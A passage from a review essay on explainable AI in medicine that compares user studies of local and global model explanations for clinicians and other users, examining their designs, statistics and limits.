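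The counterfactuals are also local, and their average rating was only 0.3 points below that of the global ranking. With ten people giving ratings, the two would have tied if three physicians had each rated the counterfactuals one point higher.

The physicians praised the global ranking because it shows at once what matters most. In the largest dataset, systolic blood pressure ranked first, followed by diastolic pressure and cholesterol. Cardiologists already know that these matter, so the chart may have been rated highly because it was familiar. The physicians did not have to use it to judge a prediction, and it would look the same for a patient with normal blood pressure whose risk came from something else.

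### What local explanations do for clinicians without a global one

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* tested local explanations without a global one, so it helps show how well local explanations work by themselves. The researchers recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. Their model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They trained it on 284,302 admissions, using 55 features measured over time.

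Each participant reviewed five cases. They first saw a table of the patient's data and ranked the five features they thought best showed the patient was at high risk. They then saw three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could change their ranking after each. They also rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

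| Measure | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation itself | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did significantly better than the other two explanation types on every measure, but all the average ratings fell between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". The differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant when, at the end, participants rated each type in general. On average, an explanation led people to move fewer than one of their five features.

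The attributions had an advantage in the ranking task. They showed the five features with the largest attributions plus any that appeared in the other two explanations, for an average of 5.6 features, compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals and rules. The question was also about the top five features, so some of the attributions' extra influence may come from how closely their format matched it.

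Clinicians therefore feel that a local explanation helps them understand the model, even though it covers only one patient. The loan experiment showed that this feeling can be mistaken, but the clinicians' study did not test whether it was. The study also used only cases that an expert had confirmed as realistic and apparently high-risk, so clinicians were probably right to trust the model more each time. It did not test whether an explanation would help them reject a false alarm.

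Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 7 of those 18 wanted all three. This is some support for showing more than one explanation, but every type offered was local. Participants who wanted a second explanation may have wanted a counterfactual beside the attributions rather than information about the rest of the cohort. Thirty of the 39 also preferred a short list of the most important features to a full one. A designer who adds a global chart would have to satisfy both this preference and the wish for several explanations.

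### Right and wrong advice on prescriptions

None of these studies tested whether clinicians could recognise bad advice, but *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2022) included wrong recommendations in an experiment with 41 medical practitioners who often use decision support systems. Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021), describes the same experiment in more detail.

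The doctors and pharmacists screened prescriptions, which means checking that a drug suits its purpose and the patient's history. For each prescription, a mock-up program showed the patient's profile and a recommendation to confirm or reject. It came with one of four explanations or none:

- **Local:** how much each feature contributed to this recommendation, or the rule behind it.
- **Example-based:** a similar patient from the data.
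- **Counterfactual:** for instance, the program rejects a prescription because the platelet count is 60, but would have confirmed it at 75 or more.
- **Global:** the overall logic of the model, as a ranking of features, a set of rules or a decision tree.

Every participant saw each of the five conditions twice, once with a correct recommendation and once with a wrong one. Each time, they made a decision and rated their trust, and interviews followed. The researchers matched explanations to patients at random, so an easy patient could not give the same explanation an advantage every time. This avoids the problem in Barbu's comparison, where everyone saw the same patient with the same interface.

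The practitioners thought the four kinds of explanation contributed differently to trust calibration. Their views also depended on whether the design suited the limits and scope of their job. The published highlights of *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* report that participants found two of the four kinds more understandable, but don't name the two. They also report that explanations in general can lead people to rely on the AI too much, so it is not clear that a global explanation would reduce the over-reliance that researchers have found with local ones.

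The study's design also makes it hard to detect small differences between the kinds of explanation. Each of the 41 participants made only one decision about wrong advice with each kind, so the share who followed it has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and practitioners who noticed may have become more suspicious than they would be at work. The researchers also wrote the recommendations and explanations with an oncologist instead of taking them from an actual model.

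Naiseh cites an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which local explanations seemed more useful than global ones for recognising an unfair model's decisions. But in the pneumonia model, the asthma pattern was much easier to see in the global plot. An unfair decision about one person can be obvious from that person's details, but a fault that slightly changes many predictions is easier to find across the whole group.

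### Several meanings of "global"

| Source of the term | What counts as global | What a clinician could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Alam and Mueller | A lesson on the system's strategy | Why a sensible system can still be wrong |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | All rules for high risk, with the patient's own rule | Which combinations of values lead to high risk |
| The 2022 study of health records, and Hossain and colleagues | A ranking of features for the whole model or dataset | What the model usually relies on |
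| Naiseh and colleagues | The model's overall logic, as a ranking, rules or a tree | What the model relies on, and sometimes how |

*Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes another meaning of "global". It cites interviews by Cai and colleagues with pathologists about a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the tool's "global properties", such as how readily it diagnoses cancer and what data its developers trained it on.

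For the three-feature diabetes model, these explanations would have little in common. A lesson on its strategy might explain that it estimates risk from past records and will miss some people. One of its rules might be that a patient with an average waist and average inactivity has a risk above 50% if glucose is above +1.25. A ranking would put glucose first, waist second and inactivity third. A description of its general properties might give the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, which a nurse could not learn from the ranking.

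Studies that use one name for the different things they test can reach opposite results without contradicting each other. MediBot's tutorial failed to keep students satisfied when the diagnosis changed, but that is not evidence against a ranking of risk factors. Likewise, the physicians' high ratings for a SHAP ranking are not evidence that they would welcome a full list of rules.

The studies also had different users. A student playing a patient wants to know what is wrong with one person, so a weekly reason is more satisfying than a general lesson. A cardiologist sees many patients, and can learn a global ranking once and use it for all of them. Clinicians also differed from one another in the study of three local explanations, where physicians considered explanations more important after using them but nurses' opinions did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses follow set protocols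 more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do.

The meaning of "global" and the type of user changed together from study to study, so no one can tell how much each affected the results. Testing the same ranking with nurses, physicians and patients would help separate the two effects.

The format of an explanation can also affect how people respond to it. In a second experiment, with 113 students, Alam and Mueller compared local explanations with no explanation. Written reasons alone were no better than no explanation on most measures, but the same reasons with charts or examples of past cases raised satisfaction while the diagnosis was in doubt. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations of a cancer risk calculator with members of the public and medical students, and found that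 the choice between text and chart often mattered more than the content.

A preference for local or global explanations can therefore be a preference for a format, such as a chart over a tutorial or a simple ranking over a LIME plot. Sivaprasad and colleagues removed most of this difference in format by writing both of their decision tree explanations as sentences, and the average ratings for completeness and understanding were nearly equal.

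## Experiments that give people both kinds of explanation

An experiment can show whether a combined display helps by comparing people who see only a local explanation, only a global one, or both. The 2023 diabetes dashboard study had no such groups. The closest experiments are mostly outside medicine, and some lack one of the three groups.

### A recommender for research papers

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) compared all three versions of a program that recommends computer science papers. The program gives a weight to each of 15,000 terms and scores a paper by the terms in it. The global explanation lists the 80 terms most related to the user's feed. The local explanation lists the two to four terms that contribute most to one paper's score. The program finds these by multiplying each term's weight by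 its TF-IDF value in that paper, much like multiplying a coefficient by a patient's value in the three-feature diabetes model. Unlike in that model, the researchers added some randomness to vary the local lists.

In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes making a feed as relevant to them as possible. Fifteen used the local and global versions in random order, and the other 15 used the combined version. Afterwards they rated their agreement with a series of statements. Those who used the combined version were more confident that they could explain how the system should change when its recommendations were off target (p = 0.015 against global alone and 0.030 against local alone).

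These p-values are uncorrected. The questionnaire allowed 22 comparisons between versions, so about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. After Radensky and colleagues corrected for this, none of their results was significant. Correcting only for the three comparisons on this statement would still leave the advantage over the local explanation at p = 0.09. The result also concerns only people's confidence, since nobody checked whether their ideas for improving the system would have worked.

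The second experiment included such checks. Another 30 researchers saw ready-made feeds with known faults. One feed was supposed to cover misinformation on social media, but the relevant papers it recommended were all about the coronavirus. Participants judged which of six recommended papers were irrelevant. They also predicted how the system would rank three new papers, which tested whether they could tell that it would wrongly put one last. The three versions did not differ significantly on either test, and the combined version no longer made people more confident.

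Speed differed only for the misinformation feed. People with both explanations took longer to find the irrelevant papers than people with only the global one (p = 0.020) or only the local one (p = 0.045). They also took longer than the global group to rank the new papers (p = 0.018). This fault was visible in the global list, where coronavirus terms appeared near the top. But each group had only seven or eight people, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. In a follow-up with time limits, no version made people clearly better at spotting errors.

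In their review of user studies, Rong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that both explanations together are better than either alone. The citation appears in a passage on self-reported understanding, which is the right place for the first experiment's confidence rating. But they leave out that the second experiment did not replicate the result, and that people with both explanations seemed slower to find errors. Someone who read only the review would think the evidence for combined displays was much stronger than it is.

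The experiments also suggest that people may not use both explanations in a combined display. In the second experiment, people with only local explanations opened them 9.3 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for people who also had the global list. In the first, nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this of the global list. The layout may partly explain this, since the first version put both explanations in one sidebar and the second made people open local explanations one at a time. A large population chart in a clinical display could similarly lead clinicians to overlook the reasons for an individual patient's risk.

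People with the combined version also wanted the local lists to vary less and stick to the highest-rated terms (p = 0.038, uncorrected). Radensky and colleagues suggest that people who can adjust the system through the global list no longer need the local list for that, so they use it only as an explanation and expect it to match the global one. If clinicians react the same way, that is another reason to derive both lists from the same attribution method.

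The rest is harder to apply to clinicians. A computer scientist can often tell from the title whether a paper is relevant, and relevance is partly a matter of taste, but a nurse can't tell at a glance whether a predicted risk of 73% is right, and can't adjust the model if it isn't.

### Predicting an image model's output

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly. They showed 78 people 40 pictures and asked whether an image model would label each one "zebra". Many of the pictures were hard cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

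Their explanations use *concepts*, which are properties such as stripes or a horse-like shape. To measure stripes, the researchers train a simple classifier to separate striped pictures from others by the activity they cause inside the network. This gives a direction that represents "striped". The prediction changes between a blank image and a given picture, and the picture's local score for stripes is roughly how much of that change lies along this direction. The global explanation averages the local scores over many pictures, so local and global explanations are directly comparable.

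Everyone received basic facts about the model, such as its accuracy and a few example predictions. One group got nothing else, a second also got the global explanation, and a third got the global explanation plus the local scores for every picture. The table shows the share of the model's outputs that each group predicted correctly. Pictures are "difficult" if fewer than 80% of participants agreed about whether the animal was a zebra.

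| Explanation | People | All pictures | Model right | Difficult | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Local and global | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Weighted by the number of pictures of each kind, the breakdown gives overall scores of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78, which do not quite match the totals. The third group scored clearly higher on both sets of figures, and the difference was significant after correction.

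Adding local explanations to global ones therefore helped a great deal. But no group had local explanations alone, so the experiment can't show whether the global explanation contributed anything. Since people with only the global explanation did no better than people with none, the local scores may account for all of the improvement. In favour of the combination, some participants reported weighting each local score by the concept's global importance. Schrouff and colleagues also point out that a task about one picture at a time is "inherently local", so it may have given the global explanation little chance to help.

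The local scores may also have revealed some of the answers. Every concept scored zero for the zebra–donkey cross, which the model did not label a zebra. A participant could learn that zeros mean "not zebra" without understanding anything about the model, and some wondered whether they could read zeros that way. This can't be the full explanation, because participants would then have done just as well on the pictures the model got wrong.

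The 11 pictures the model got wrong matter most for clinicians, who already see the predicted risk on the screen and need to know when to doubt it. On those pictures, the third group's advantage over the others was less than one picture and was not significant. The participants were also machine learning researchers and practitioners, with about six years' experience on average. Clinicians without machine learning training might find scores of this kind much harder to use.

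Research on game-playing programs offers a more complete design. Radensky and colleagues cite an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which people who saw both kinds of explanation were best at evaluating such programs. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes two studies with four conditions, which test the two kinds of explanation separately and together. The global explanation is a set of clips that an algorithm selects to summarise how the program plays. A local explanation must refer to a moment in the game, so the conditions without this summary use randomly sampled moments instead. Participants then try to rank the program's priorities. A medical experiment could use the same four conditions more easily, because each patient is already a case to explain.

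### Choosing the more trustworthy model

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied trust calibration with 196 people recruited online. Participants imagined that they ran a company and had to choose an AI system that reads handwritten digits. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a visual explanation with a global and a local part. The global part was a map of the whole dataset that marked each image as certain or uncertain for the model. The local part showed a few of those images so that participants could see whether the "uncertain" digits were hard to read.

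No group saw only the map or only the examples, so the study can only compare the combined display with plain figures. Any effect could come from either the map or the examples.

The visual group rated two models with identical accuracy, one of which had many more uncertain images. They rated their trust in the other model 0.6 points higher on a six-point scale (p < 0.001). The models differed in both their maps and their example images, so this result doesn't separate the effects of the two either. Of the 85 people who answered a question about what had decided their trust, 36 cited the number of certain or uncertain points on the map and 29 cited the individual images.

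Newen and colleagues take this even split as a reason to show both parts, since someone who finds one confusing can use the other. That is a reasonable argument for offering a choice, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people understand more by reading the two together, because many of these participants seem to have relied on one part.

The visual explanation did not make people more satisfied (p = 0.25) or raise their trust compared with the figures alone (p = 0.93). The paper reports that people mistrusted the visual explanation more and calls this statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.070. Some participants found the map's background colours confusing.

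The task is more like a hospital choosing between two risk models than a physician making a decision about a patient. Participants never had to decide whether to believe a particular prediction, so the study measured whether they trusted the better model, which is only one part of calibrated trust.

### Combining two global explanations of a diabetes model

In *EXMOS*, 70 health professionals tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Its training data came from 768 women and had obvious faults, including a suspicious number of zeros. Participants could remove features, exclude extreme values or let the program correct common problems, then retrain the model and see its new accuracy. They had 15 minutes to raise accuracy as far as they could from 80%.

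The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three dashboards. The data-centric dashboard showed each feature's distribution, some notable facts about the data and a data quality score. The model-centric one showed a SHAP ranking and the main rules behind the predictions. The third included everything from the other two.

The experiment gives evidence about combining two kinds of global explanation, "about the model" and "about the data", which form the bottom row of the first section's table. No one saw an explanation for an individual patient, so the experiment doesn't test whether local and global explanations work well together.

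| Measure | Data-centric | Model-centric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who raised the model's accuracy | 59% | 40% | 89% |
| Manual attempts that raised it | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Seconds per successful manual attempt | 18 | 42 | 15 |

The combined group ended with significantly more accurate models than the data-centric group (p = 0.004) and the model-centric group (p = 0.001). They also reported a higher workload and spent longer on the dashboard. The three groups did not differ significantly in tested understanding (p = 0.67), self-reported understanding (p = 0.85) or trust (p = 0.85).

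The researchers conclude that the extra workload did no harm to trust or understanding. The data show no sign of a loss or a gain in either, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate loss. People with the combined dashboard made better changes to the model but did not score better on questions about it, possibly because they could see the accuracy after every attempt and keep whatever worked.

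The group sizes raise a more serious doubt. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who had not finished the tasks or the questionnaire, which left 25 in the data-centric group, 27 in the model-centric group and only 18 in the combined group. If each group started with roughly 31 people, the combined group lost about 13 and the other two lost about six and four. Perhaps people who struggled with the busiest dashboard gave up, leaving only the more capable or determined.

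This could change the result. The published percentages mean that 16 people succeeded with both kinds of explanation, 16 in one of the other groups and 10 in the last. If everyone who dropped out counts as unsuccessful, 16 of about 31 people succeeded with the combined dashboard, which is no better than the more successful of the other two groups. The paper does not give the original group sizes, and random assignment can produce uneven groups, so the combined dashboard's lead may well be real, but it is less certain than it looks from the p-values.

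It is also unclear which single kind of explanation did better. The figures of 59% and 40% fit groups of 27 and 25 people respectively, but the paper reports those sizes the other way round. Either way, the difference in final accuracy between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.10).

The researchers then interviewed 30 other health professionals who had tried one of the dashboards. Sixteen considered global model-centric explanations insufficient by themselves. Many preferred to rely on their own knowledge of which features mattered, and one said that glucose is the most important variable for diabetes whatever the algorithm estimates. Eleven said that local explanations would make the global ones more useful, and one of them wanted information on individual patients to plan their care. These participants had not seen any local explanations, so their answers show demand for them but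 don't establish that they would help.

Correcting a model's training data is also a different job from judging a patient's risk, and is closer to the review a hospital should carry out before using a model. *EXMOS* gives some support for showing reviewers both the model's rules and the data behind them, at least if they have time to study a full screen.

### Does the type of task explain the conflict?

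Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that global explanations help in some studies and not in others because the studies ask people to judge different things. When people judge a forecast, such as whether someone will commit another crime, from a table of numbers, they can't easily see how the numbers lead to the prediction. A global explanation helps by showing how the model uses the numbers. People judging a text or a picture can form an opinion by looking at it, so a global explanation only adds work.

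If this is right, it is good news for clinical displays, because a patient's risk of diabetes in the next five years is a forecast from tabular data. Nobody can look up whether the patient will develop diabetes, or tell from a waist measurement how much it affects the model's prediction.

But Ziadeh and Knoche cite only two studies for the claim that global explanations add work without improving results, and neither fits their account well. One is *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021). In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's forecast, either alone, with a global explanation or with a local one, and could revise their estimate. Some also learned what each couple had decided.

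Neither explanation reliably moved people closer to the AI's forecast, which was the researchers' measure of trust, and neither improved their accuracy much. Learning the true outcomes raised trust more. No one saw both explanations, so the experiment did not test combining them. However, the task was a forecast from ages, ratings and other tabular data, where a global explanation should help according to Ziadeh and Knoche. They write that the studies without an effect involved information such as text, but their overview table classifies this one as a forecast based on quantitative data.

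The other study, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that mark the comments on which a moderation model can be trusted. The model would then act only on comments containing those words. The task involves text, as the account requires, but not forecasting. The researchers report that explanations made people more efficient at finding good keywords, and they found weak evidence that explanations improved people's experience. These findings are hard to reconcile with a summary in which global explanations only add to the workload.

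The experiments in this section provide a further test:

| Experiment | What people judged | Result for global explanations | Does it fit the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radensky and colleagues | Titles and abstracts | No clear gain in accuracy from adding one; possibly slower | Mostly |
| Schrouff and colleagues | Pictures | No gain from a global explanation alone | Yes, but perhaps for another reason |
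| Newen and colleagues | Two models that read digits | No group saw only the global map or only the example images | Can't tell |
| *EXMOS* | A model trained on tabular data | Every group had one | Can't tell |
| Ahn and colleagues | Forecasts from tabular data | No reliable gain in trust | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Comments | Explanations, local and global, improved efficiency | No |

Radensky's result fits only if we set aside the first experiment, where people with both explanations felt more confident. Schrouff's result doesn't fit, though it appears to because everyone could see the pictures. The pictures showed people whether the animal was a zebra, but the question was what the model would label it. People couldn't check that for themselves, so if the account is right, the global explanation should have been useful.

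John-Mathews's loan experiment gives the account some support. The data were tabular, and showing people a full points table for the model raised their scores on a test of understanding. However, that table fully described a simple model, whereas a feature ranking leaves most of the model out, so the amount of information in a global explanation could matter as much as the type of data.

People's knowledge of the subject could also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche rely heavily on a study by Wang and Yin, which they cite in one place as evidence that global explanations help and in another as evidence that they make no difference. Both can be true, because the study included more than one task. Ahn and colleagues instead describe the study as finding that no explanation improved trust calibration where participants knew little about the subject, but that two of the four kinds tested helped modestly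 where they knew more.

This second explanation might suit clinicians even better, since they know far more about risk factors than online workers know about speed dating. A physician can recognise that a lower risk for asthma patients is suspicious, while a layperson would probably accept it. Ziadeh and Knoche write that people with expertise in a field rely more on global explanations than on local ones, but they cite Wang and Yin's study, whose participants were online workers. Only 12 of the 41 papers in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey tested a system with the kind of professional it was meant for.

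Expertise can also make a global explanation redundant, as it did for the participant in *EXMOS* who already knew that glucose ranked first. None of these experiments included a hidden fault like the asthma pattern for health professionals to find, so none tested whether a global explanation can show experts something they didn't know.
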